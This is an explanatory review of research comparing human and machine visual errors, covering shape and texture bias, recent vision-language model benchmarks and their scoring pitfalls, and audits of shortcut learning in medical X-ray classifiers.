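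The broad order was still fairly stable. The average rank correlation between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88 (Kendall's tau), which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. The data can therefore separate good models from poor ones, but they cannot show which of two closely ranked models sees more like a person. Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 answers per observer, at a difficulty where accuracy is around 75% and never above 90%.

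Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, objected to something else, the practice of averaging over distortions of very different difficulty. Blur and noise have no common unit, and at the strongest settings people are only guessing, so their errors cannot agree with anyone's. Xu and colleagues put 14 of the sets on a single scale according to how much each distortion lowers human accuracy:

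Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u.

Here l_d and l_u are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, expressed as log-odds, and s_u is the standard deviation on undistorted pictures. Suppose that people average 90% on undistorted pictures (log-odds of 2.2), with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 75% on blurred ones (log-odds of 1.1). The blur then scores about −3.7 and counts as equally difficult to any other distortion with that score, however different the pictures look.

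The distortions fell into four groups by difficulty. Xu and colleagues excluded the hardest group, where people did no better than chance, and divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. Among 31 models, those trained on pictures with captions (versions of CLIP and a related model called BLIP) had the most consistently high agreement with people. On mild distortions, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, agreed with people more than vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. The order reversed on severe distortions. A ranking of models on slightly degraded images would therefore be a poor guide to their ranking on badly degraded ones.

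No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues reused the human data from the 2021 study, which had only four people per condition, so their result does not independently confirm the earlier one. They also did not test current general-purpose models that answer questions in text.

### Errors of classifiers that outperform people

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, trained 13 classifiers on human annotators' labels for undistorted pictures from CIFAR-10. Measured against the correct labels, three sets of human annotations were 81.9–82.8% accurate. The classifiers were all more accurate than the human labels they had learned from, scoring 84.5–90.0%.

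Even so, the classifiers made some errors that people did not. They tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when the researchers trained them on different annotators' labels or changed the network design. People were more accurate than a classifier when its confidence was low. Classifiers did much better on pictures that were easy for other classifiers, while people did only slightly better on them.

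Both people and classifiers did worse on pictures that people took longer to label or disagreed about. Human difficulty is therefore a useful warning sign of classifier errors, but classifiers can still mislabel pictures that people find easy.

Some of the human errors may have been careless clicks rather than misperceptions, since the annotators were labelling tiny pictures online. Careless errors are unlikely to fall on the same pictures as a classifier's errors, so they would make human and machine vision look more different than they are. They would not affect the finding that classifiers resemble each other.

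### Shape and texture

A popular explanation for the difference in errors is that people recognise objects by shape and networks by texture. It comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019), which tested people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on pictures that software had repainted with the texture of another picture. For example, people called a cat with the skin of an elephant a cat, while a standard network called it an elephant.

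An observer's shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was about 96% for people and about 22% for ResNet-50. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with uninformative textures raised its shape bias to about 81%, so its preference for texture came at least partly from the training pictures.

Later models moved closer to people on this measure. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found a higher shape bias in vision transformers than in most standard convolutional networks, though no model matched people. Across five networks with different amounts of adversarial training, shape bias rose with each increase in training. But a human-like preference for shape evidently doesn't guarantee human-like robustness, because the same training made networks worse at handling random image damage, and rotating the images by 90 degrees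 cut accuracy by 50%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the mixed pictures were a poor test. The "texture" included colours and recognisable parts of objects, and it covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. And an observer forced to choose between two cues may choose the more conspicuous one, even if it normally relies on the other.

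They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also destroys the shape of most parts. Both leave the texture in place. A smoothing filter removes much of the texture but keeps the edges. Twenty people and a range of classifiers sorted 800 photographs and their altered versions into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

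| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 shuffle, where a network that recognised objects mainly by texture should have done well. It did much better on the 3 × 3 shuffle, which leaves larger parts intact. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend more on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, than on texture or the overall outline.

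That seems a better account than a simple preference for texture, but the basic ResNet-50 still relied on fine surface detail far more than people did. Smoothing the texture reduced the network's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by about 2%. The test is also flawed because shuffling creates artificial edges. Modern training methods often include similar damage, so some networks may have done well because they had been trained on such images. The researchers chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, which may have favoured networks of that kind.

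The cue a network relies on also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same kind of network on medical images, it generally relied more on colour, and on aerial and satellite images it relied more on texture. This makes sense because colour carries diagnostic information in stained tissue and skin, and a field or a housing estate has no characteristic outline. A change in lighting or tissue stain might therefore reduce the accuracy of such systems more than experiments with photographs of cats would suggest.

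### Training models on human judgements

The training pictures evidently affect how human-like a model's vision is, so another approach is to train on human judgements directly. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They started from experiments in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. These choices can show that people consider a dog more like a fish than like a chair, which ordinary labels such as "dog" don't record.

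The researchers trained a "teacher" model to imitate these choices and used it to produce human-like judgements about many more pictures. They then adjusted existing vision models to fit the teacher's judgements. The adjusted models matched people better on similarity tasks involving both fine and broad distinctions. They also did better on several ordinary machine-learning tasks and on images unlike their training data.

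This suggests that closeness to people and robustness can improve together, which is encouraging. But a system that judges similarity more as people do won't necessarily fail on the same pictures as they do. Human-like failures also may not suit every system. Xu and colleagues argue that such failures are easier to predict and more acceptable to users, which is a good reason to want them in a system that works alone. But a system that checks a person's work is more useful if it makes different errors from that person.

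### When a comparison is fair

A poor score can reflect the test more than the ability being tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies psychology's distinction between what a system does on one occasion (performance) and what it can do (competence). A child who knows a rule of grammar may still break it when tired. Firestone recommends putting human-like limits on machines, putting machine-like limits on people, and adapting the task to each when an identical task would favour one side. For example, a network receives exact pixel values, while the human eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a person may miss a tiny change because of the limits of the eye.

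*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which such an adjustment removed an apparent difference. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs until people could only just recognise the object. Cropping slightly further caused a sharp drop in human recognition but no similar drop in machine recognition, which seemed to reveal a basic difference between the two. However, the researchers had found the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues instead searched for the smallest crops that a network could recognise, the network's recognition also dropped sharply with slightly more cropping.

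They also warn that a high score doesn't show that a network solved a task the way a person would. In another of their experiments, a network learned to tell closed outlines from open ones, a task that seems to require following a whole line. But a network that could use only small patches of the picture also did well, so some local cue made following the line unnecessary.

*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), from the University of Plymouth, follows Firestone's recommendations. In one experiment, 25 people sorted 600 photographs into ten categories. The photographs came from ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places. When people saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, they were 92% accurate, better than all the convolutional networks and about level with the best recent model, CoCa. At 50 milliseconds, they were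 86% accurate. CoCa and both vision transformers scored higher than that, though the statistical evidence for a real difference was weak.

Most of the models had received extra training on the relevant categories and chose only among those. When the task was to name the object freely, people stayed accurate, but the models became less accurate unless they had extra training. A machine may therefore match people at recognising objects only when it chooses from a short, prepared list of answers.

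For someone deciding whether to use a system, the relevant comparison gives the person and the machine what each would have in use, even if their limits are then unequal. A 200-millisecond display is reasonable for studying how vision works, but a radiologist can look at a scan for minutes and compare it with earlier ones. So although the best models beat people at a first glance in 2021, this is weak evidence that they would beat a person at work. Similarly, when the purpose is to find tumours, there is no need to deprive the machine of its exact pixel values or its freedom from fatigue.

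### Human errors that look strange from outside

People also make errors that look absurd to an observer. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

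If a machine missed something so obvious, articles would probably cite it as evidence that AI is stupid. The usual explanation for the radiologists' error is that they were concentrating on small, round, bright spots and took little notice of anything else. This is a failure of performance in Firestone's sense, since the same people could easily recognise a gorilla. Similar failures could still have serious consequences, because real scans sometimes contain important abnormalities that nobody asked the radiologist to look for.

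A program trained only to find nodules would probably not report the gorilla either, for the related reason that its task gives it no category for one. A strange error is by itself a poor reason to doubt how well a person or a machine does its assigned job. It is evidence that such failures are possible, but one gorilla in one scan is not enough to estimate how often radiologists miss real unexpected findings, nor is one absurd answer enough to estimate how often a classifier will fail.

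## Tests built from images that people find easy

Researchers measure how often systems fail on images that people find easy by collecting many such images and counting the errors. ImageNet was the best-known test of this kind for classifiers. In its yearly contest, a program made five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to, and its answer counted as correct if any of the five was right.

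Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, had a person take the same test as the networks. After some practice, he labelled 1,500 photographs and got 5.1% wrong. The best networks had a lower error rate by 2015. But this "human level" was one person's score, and a second annotator with less practice did much worse. Many of the human errors had little to do with eyesight, such as confusing similar breeds of dog or forgetting that a category existed.

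Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The models ranked in almost the same order, which suggests that the new photographs were slightly harder and that the developers had not simply tuned their models to the old test. Classifiers from 2019 lost 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions.

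ImageNet-A is a more extreme case because it contains only natural photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Other networks of the time scored only a few per cent on it, but a version of CLIP has since scored 77.5%. On ObjectNet, the best recent model is roughly as accurate as people who get only a glance at each image.

As models improved, faulty labels made up more of their apparent errors. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed the remaining ImageNet mistakes of leading models by hand. They judged that nearly half were not mistakes, often because a photograph showed several things and the label named only one. About 40% were still obviously wrong to a human reviewer. A small difference between two scores near the top of ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at recognizing images.

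### Four tests of vision-language models

Researchers can ask vision-language models not only to name objects but also to answer questions about details that people notice easily. Vo and colleagues changed one detail in pictures of familiar things. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects visual puzzles of the kind that young children solve. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures that people have to inspect for several seconds. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger set of short questions on subjects ranging from charts to mirror images.

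| Test | Researchers | Size | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias | Vo and colleagues | 464 pictures, each at three sizes | o4-mini, 20.3% | about 45% to 96%, with limited time |
| BabyVision | Chen and colleagues | 388 questions | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 49.7% | 94.1% |
| ActiveVision | Zhang and colleagues | 85 questions | GPT-5.5, 10.6% | 96.1% |
| HumanSightBench | Su and colleagues | 2,876 questions | GPT-6 Astra, 65.6% with three tries | no separate score |

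The altered pictures in VLMBias include animals with an extra leg, shoes with a fourth Adidas stripe and chessboards with an extra row. The test also includes optical illusions, about half of them changed so that the well-known answer is wrong, and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. Vo and colleagues first checked that five models from 2025 knew the ordinary versions of the familiar subjects, and all five scored 100%. The models averaged 17.05% on the test itself. The illusion questions raise that average, because they have yes-or-no answers and guessing gives 50%. The average on the other six kinds of picture was 11.4%.

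Chen and colleagues based the BabyVision test on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. Its puzzles include following a line through a tangle, matching a figure to its shadow and counting the blocks in a stack. Sixteen adults took the full test, and children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a 20-question version. On that version, most of the leading models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. All the children came from a single school population, so the age comparisons are rough.

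The ActiveVision pictures began as computer drawings, which gave Zhang and colleagues an exact answer to every question. An image generator then turned the drawings into realistic scenes, so that a tangle of curves became ropes on driftwood. The generator could have changed the right answer by adding or losing a rope, but this can't have happened often, because three people averaged 96.1%. They needed about 34 seconds per question. GPT-5.5 answered 9 of the 85 questions correctly and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. With so few questions, its true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 19%.

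Su and colleagues generally kept a question only if three adults independently gave the right answer. The adults could zoom in and had 60 seconds for each question. This filter is a good way to exclude ambiguous questions, but it leaves no independent human score to compare with the models' scores. Some of the questions may also not be very easy. The answer to one published example is 106 rings, which would be hard to count in 60 seconds.

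The scores in the last row of the table count a question as solved if at least one of three tries is right. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6%, but its average accuracy on a single try could be as low as 21.9%, if exactly one try was right on every question it solved, or as high as 65.6%, if all three were. If all questions were equally hard and the tries were independent, a single-try accuracy of 30% would be enough to reach the published score, since 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. Chen and colleagues instead averaged three runs, so the table doesn't show that HumanSightBench is easier than BabyVision.

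### When expectations override the image

When models fail on altered pictures, they usually give the answer that fits the familiar version. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, 75.7% of all answers were of this kind, such as four legs for a five-legged puma, which is much more systematic than miscounting. Two of the models also gave the same answer about 93% of the time over five runs, and reported an average confidence of 91% while being right about 18% of the time. Repeating the question or asking for the model's confidence would therefore not have warned a user of the errors.

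Several experiments suggest that learned expectations cause many of these errors. Removing the background, which makes the subject less recognisable, raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. Adding the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. In two families of models, larger versions tended to do worse and gave the expected answer more often, perhaps because they had learned more about what to expect. Telling models to use only what was visible raised accuracy by just 1.9 points.

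Models make the same kind of error with text. Su and colleagues showed four models a speech bubble containing the made-up word "cirto", and all four read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. A system that silently corrects what it reads may suit ordinary documents, but it would be a poor choice for checking spelling or copying serial numbers.

Models can also fill in a detail from the rest of the picture, even when they can't have memorised the subject. Vo and colleagues invented patterned grids for their test, and over half of the wrong counts for the odd cell followed the pattern of the surrounding cells.

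Vo and colleagues also tested whether the language model received information about the extra leg. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time. The complete model, given the same task, was right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the pictures. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides that information.

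This is good evidence that the encoder's output differed between the two kinds of picture, but it doesn't prove that the leg caused the difference. An image editor had added the fifth leg, so the simple classifier may have detected traces of the editing. The override also can't fully explain the errors. When the researchers cropped the pictures to show only the legs, the expectation weakened and the complete model answered "four" less often (78.3% of the time), yet its accuracy fell to 42.0%.

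### Looking once and putting the image into words

Expectations are a poor explanation for failures on ActiveVision, because most of its shapes and paths are random and there is no familiar answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the problem is how models take in an image. A person counting patches on a cloth looks around, remembers which patches they have counted and looks again when unsure. The models appear to encode the image once, as a fixed sequence of numerical pieces, and reason from those. A model could in principle return to different pieces as it reasons, so the researchers treat repeated inspection as a question about how models behave.

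Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much. Raising GPT-5.5 from the lowest setting to the highest increased the cost per question nearly a hundredfold, but accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. At the lowest setting, the model did no better with the picture than without it. On a subset of the altered pictures, Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. They attribute the decline to overthinking, but models may also write more when a question is harder.

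Chen and colleagues give a related explanation, which they call the "verbalization bottleneck". In their view, models turn an image into something like language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever doesn't fit into words. This works well for "a red car on a road" but loses the exact curve of a jigsaw piece, so a model ends up comparing several pieces that all have "a shoulder on the right".

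The researchers trained one model further on 1,400 similar puzzles, rewarding correct answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suggest that the training mainly improved written reasoning, which helps little with following a line. The scores fit their explanation but are indirect evidence from one small model.

To test whether words were the main obstacle, Chen and colleagues asked three image generators to mark the solutions to 280 of the puzzles on the pictures. The best generator solved 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes. This suggests that removing the need for words is not enough by itself, though the comparison is loose because image generators differ in many other ways from systems that answer in text.

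### Counting, tracing and checking

On ActiveVision's counting tasks, models reported too few items, and the shortfall grew with the true number. When asked to list points along a path, they usually lost the path within the first one or two steps. When Zhang and colleagues asked for differences between two panels, models tended to report none, and some runs missed every real difference.

Strict scoring does not explain these results. Answers had to match exactly, so a model that got each step of a six-step path right 90% of the time would complete only about 53% of the paths (0.9⁶). But such a model would usually get well into a path before making a mistake, and would sometimes finish it. None of the models finished a path in 18 runs on three such tasks.

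A natural remedy is to let the model write a program that does the counting. Zhang and colleagues gave the questions to three coding agents, which could write and run image-processing code and look at the results. The agents scored 24.7%, 37.6% and 50.6%, a large improvement. They did best when they could cut out a shape and search for copies of it. They still had difficulty following paths, answering 1, 3 and 10 of 25 questions correctly, and none of them counted tangled loops correctly.

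Some of the remaining errors came from agents trusting bad code. In one maze, an agent's program classified a shadowed hedge as a path and so joined two openings that were not connected. The agent looked at the resulting picture and accepted it, although the error was visible. Agents with tools therefore still need good vision to check what the tools produce. The agents also took 12 to 15 minutes per question and cost between $2.74 and $7.63, while people needed about half a minute.

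Training models to count can help. Vo and colleagues report that two models trained specifically for counting averaged 36.0% on the study's altered pictures, about twice the score of the leading general models. That score is still poor, but the difference suggests that some of the weakness comes from what developers train models to do.

The explanations are compatible, and most of these experiments can't separate them. A model that fails to count the objects in a crowded picture may well give the usual number instead. Su and colleagues warn that wrong answers in their test could also come from misunderstanding the question, the answer format or errors by the language model that marked the answers. For a user deciding whether to trust a count, the cause may matter less than the fact that models often struggle with questions people find easy.

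### Describing a scene

Models do much better on tests of a different skill. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, asked nine models from 2017 to 2025 to describe each of 200 images in a sentence. Half were photographs of everyday scenes from a standard collection, and half were film frames chosen because they required some understanding of what people were doing. In one frame, a boy laughs and winces as a nurse gives him an injection. A 2017 model described it as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", whereas a 2024 model recognised the injection and the boy's reaction.

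The researchers collected 20 human descriptions of each image and had 50 other people vote for the best, which became the standard. They then measured how close each model's sentence was to it in meaning, and did the same for the four runners-up and the bottom four human descriptions. On the film scenes, the older models scored below even the bottom four. The recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, scored close to the runners-up on both kinds of image. They rarely missed an important object or mentioned one that wasn't there.

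Film frames are widely available online, so the models might have seen these frames in training. Murlidaran and Eckstein checked this with 100 new pictures that nobody had posted online. The recent models again did about as well as people, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

The scoring is more open to doubt. The researchers measured similarity of meaning with software from the Gemini and GPT families, and all the recent models came from the same two families. They showed that these measures agreed well with human raters, but only on descriptions by three of the older models. The software might therefore give somewhat higher scores to sentences written in the style of its own family. Asking for a one-sentence summary also makes the test easier, because the summary can leave out whatever the writer didn't notice.

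Even so, the result seems broadly right, and it doesn't contradict the failures at counting. To describe a scene well, a model has to recognise the main objects and work out what is probably happening. Knowing what usually happens in hospitals helps a lot with that. The same kind of knowledge misleads a model counting the legs of a five-legged dog, because the usual answer is wrong. A model can therefore describe a street scene very well and still miscount the people in it. Murlidaran and Eckstein themselves warn against concluding that models have reached human level on all perceptual tasks.

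### Why these scores are not failure rates

Su and colleagues checked that people could answer their questions, then removed the ones that models already answered reliably. This keeps a test useful for measuring progress, because a question that every model gets right doesn't help compare them. But it means the score doesn't measure how often a model fails in general on questions that people find easy.

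Suppose that researchers write 10,000 easy questions and model A gets 9,500 right. They keep only the 500 that it got wrong. Model A scores 0% on the resulting test, although its error rate on easy questions is 5%. Model B also got 9,500 of the original questions right, but only 200 of its errors were the same as A's, so it scores 60% on the test. The two models are equally accurate on the original questions, but B would look far better to anyone who saw only the test scores.

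In general, if researchers keep a share k of the questions, the error rate on the original collection is

e = k × e_kept + (1 − k) × e_removed.

GPT-6 Astra failed 34.4% of the questions in HumanSightBench on all three tries. If the screening had kept a tenth of the original questions and Astra could solve all the others, its failure rate on the whole collection would be 3.4%. If the screening had kept half, the rate would be 17.2%. Su and colleagues do not state how many questions they removed or which models they used for screening, so readers cannot calculate the actual rate. They acknowledge that the screening's effect on the ranking is unknown and that the scores do not estimate everyday error rates. ImageNet-A has the same limitation, since its makers chose photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong.

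The other three tests don't seem to have selected individual questions in this way. Chen and colleagues describe no step that removed questions because models could answer them, and Zhang and colleagues took five examples from each of their picture-making programs. Scores on these tests are therefore better estimates of how models do on tasks of those kinds. But the researchers still chose the kinds of task, and Zhang and colleagues designed theirs so that a short description of the picture would not be enough. An average over 17 such tasks doesn't give the error rate for the questions people actually ask.

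In tests with altered pictures, the rate that matters depends on what the model is used for. Almost all dogs have four legs, so a model that always answers "four" would rarely mislead someone sorting holiday photographs, but it would be useless to someone looking for unusual dogs. Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?". The models were right on 100% of the ordinary pictures and 25.1% of the altered ones, so as detectors of altered pictures they had a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of about 25%. Checking products for a missing screw is a similar task because the aim is to find the rare item that differs from the rest.

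### How quickly the scores change

Any of these figures can go out of date within months. Su and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on the same questions with the same image settings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.2% overall, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6%. Some of the gap could come from the screening, if it used the older model, but a difference this large probably reflects some real progress.

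The progress was uneven. The table compares the two models on some of the abilities in the test. A question again counts as solved if any of three tries was right.

| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following lines | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Reading text exactly | 137 | 16.8% | 45.3% |
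| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% |

The improvement in following lines is striking because earlier models failed so completely at tracing paths. The evidence for it comes from only 25 questions, which may be easier than the rope questions in ActiveVision. But Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, so the best score they reported, 10.6%, may already understate what the leading models can do. Counting also improved, but even with three tries the best model failed almost three-quarters of the questions.

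A rising score can also mean that developers have trained their models on similar questions. BabyVision and ActiveVision made their questions public so that others could check the results, but this also makes it easier for developers to prepare for the tests. Chen and colleagues raised one model's score by 4.8 points by training it on only 1,400 puzzles, yet it got no better at following lines. A higher total on a public test is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved at the ability a user needs, unless the score for that ability has also risen.

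## Audits of what a classifier relied on

A classifier can label an image correctly by relying on the wrong cue. If the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, that cue usually works on them too, so the test score doesn't reveal the error. Researchers therefore audit classifiers to find out which cues their answers depend on.

### How a classifier learns a shortcut

Training rewards any cue that predicts the label, so a network can learn a shortcut unrelated to the disease. For example, one X-ray machine at hospital A might print a small mark in the corner of each image, and staff might use that machine mostly for very ill patients. Suppose the mark appears on 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. A classifier that labels an X-ray as pneumonia whenever it detects the mark then has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, so it is 90% accurate without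 using the lungs. At hospital B, half of the X-rays in each group have the mark, and the same classifier is 50% accurate, no better than chance. The table compares it with a classifier that uses a real sign, a shadow in the lungs that appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others.

| | Mark, with pneumonia | Mark, without pneumonia | Accuracy using the mark | Accuracy using the shadow |
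|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Hospital B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

A network could use both cues, but this might not help. Suppose that half of the patients have pneumonia and that, within each group, the mark and the shadow are independent. At hospital A, the mark's presence multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 9 and its absence divides them by 9. For the shadow, the factor is 4. The mark outweighs the shadow whenever the two disagree, so the most accurate classifier for hospital A gives the same answers as the mark alone. Training that works as intended can therefore produce a classifier that is useless at hospital B.

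### Testing at another hospital

The simplest audit is to test the classifier on images from a place that supplied none of its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

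Much of the higher score could have come from recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one gave an AUC of 0.861. This works because, in nearly three-quarters of the possible pairs of an X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of these X-rays.

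Zech and colleagues tested whether networks use differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, in which 5% of patients had pneumonia. When the disease was equally common at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had it, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the results are still good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

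A classifier may score lower at a new hospital without having used a shortcut, because the patients may be harder to diagnose or the labels may follow different rules. At Mount Sinai, for example, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. Scores also don't always fall at a new hospital. Networks trained at only one of the two hospitals did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from their own hospital.

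### Changing part of the image

Researchers can find out which cue a classifier uses by changing one part of an image and leaving the rest alone. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Many early COVID-19 detectors had learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a detector the same way, with 408 positive X-rays collected mostly from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

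The researchers suspected that the detector relied on the side markers, which show the patient's left or right. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Any edit might disturb a network, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these had as large an effect on the positive image, and only about four did on the negative one. The test used only one pair of images, but such large effects are hard to explain unless the detector relied on the markers.

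DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a shortcut can still work at a new hospital. They showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from hospitals outside the training data. If more men than women were infected at every hospital, a detector could use sex as a cue and still pass an external test. *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) cites a systematic review of 62 COVID-19 imaging models, which found that bias or flawed methods made all of them unfit for clinical use.

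Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, blacked out the area of chest X-rays where a radiologist had marked the abnormality. Gemma-4-26B, a vision-language model, then changed 29.8% of its correct answers, compared with 9.6% when the researchers hid an area of the same size at a comparable position in the chest and 3.0% when they hid one in a corner. The marked area evidently mattered, but the model kept most of its correct answers without it.

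An image classifier in the same study, built on the RAD-DINO network, changed only 6.3% of its correct answers when the marked area was hidden, though it was the most accurate system at telling whether an abnormality was present. Masking alone cannot show whether it used a shortcut or real signs of disease elsewhere in the X-ray. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) reports that cropping medical images to exactly the right area made every tested model less accurate, by 0.9 to 18.0 percentage points, which suggests the surroundings contain useful information.

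### Splitting the results by subgroup

Some shortcuts come from medical treatment. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it with a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) audited a classifier for this condition. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain.

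The researchers then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was present. The classifier had an AUC of 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. The difference was not visible in its overall AUC of 0.87, partly because 80% of the cases had drains. This is a serious failure because patients with drains are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Testing at another hospital might not reveal the problem, since doctors elsewhere use drains too.

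The gap doesn't prove that the classifier relied on drains, because cases with drains could be easier to classify for some other reason. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives stronger evidence. It reports that classifiers were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, even in patients who didn't have the condition.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden subgroups. Experts can list subgroups in advance and test the classifier on each. This showed that a hip fracture detector caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. However, this method misses any subgroup the experts didn't think of. Experts can instead look for patterns in the errors, as with the drains, though they may overlook rare ones. Software can also group images that the network represents similarly. For pneumothorax, 17% of cases in a group with many errors had drains,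 compared with 84% in a group with few errors. On a set of bone X-rays, the same software barely separated the subgroups.

Recent audits find similar problems in newer systems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models with good average accuracy can fail badly on particular findings. One group of patients may seem to get worse results only because its members have different diseases, so the paper compares groups with the same mix of findings. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that splitting results by recorded attributes, such as age or sex, misses failures caused by unrecorded image properties.

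### Taking the image away

A vision-language model can also use the text of a question as a shortcut. Models that count four legs on a five-legged dog are answering from what is typical of dogs rather than from the image. On some medical tests, models can score points without using the image at all.

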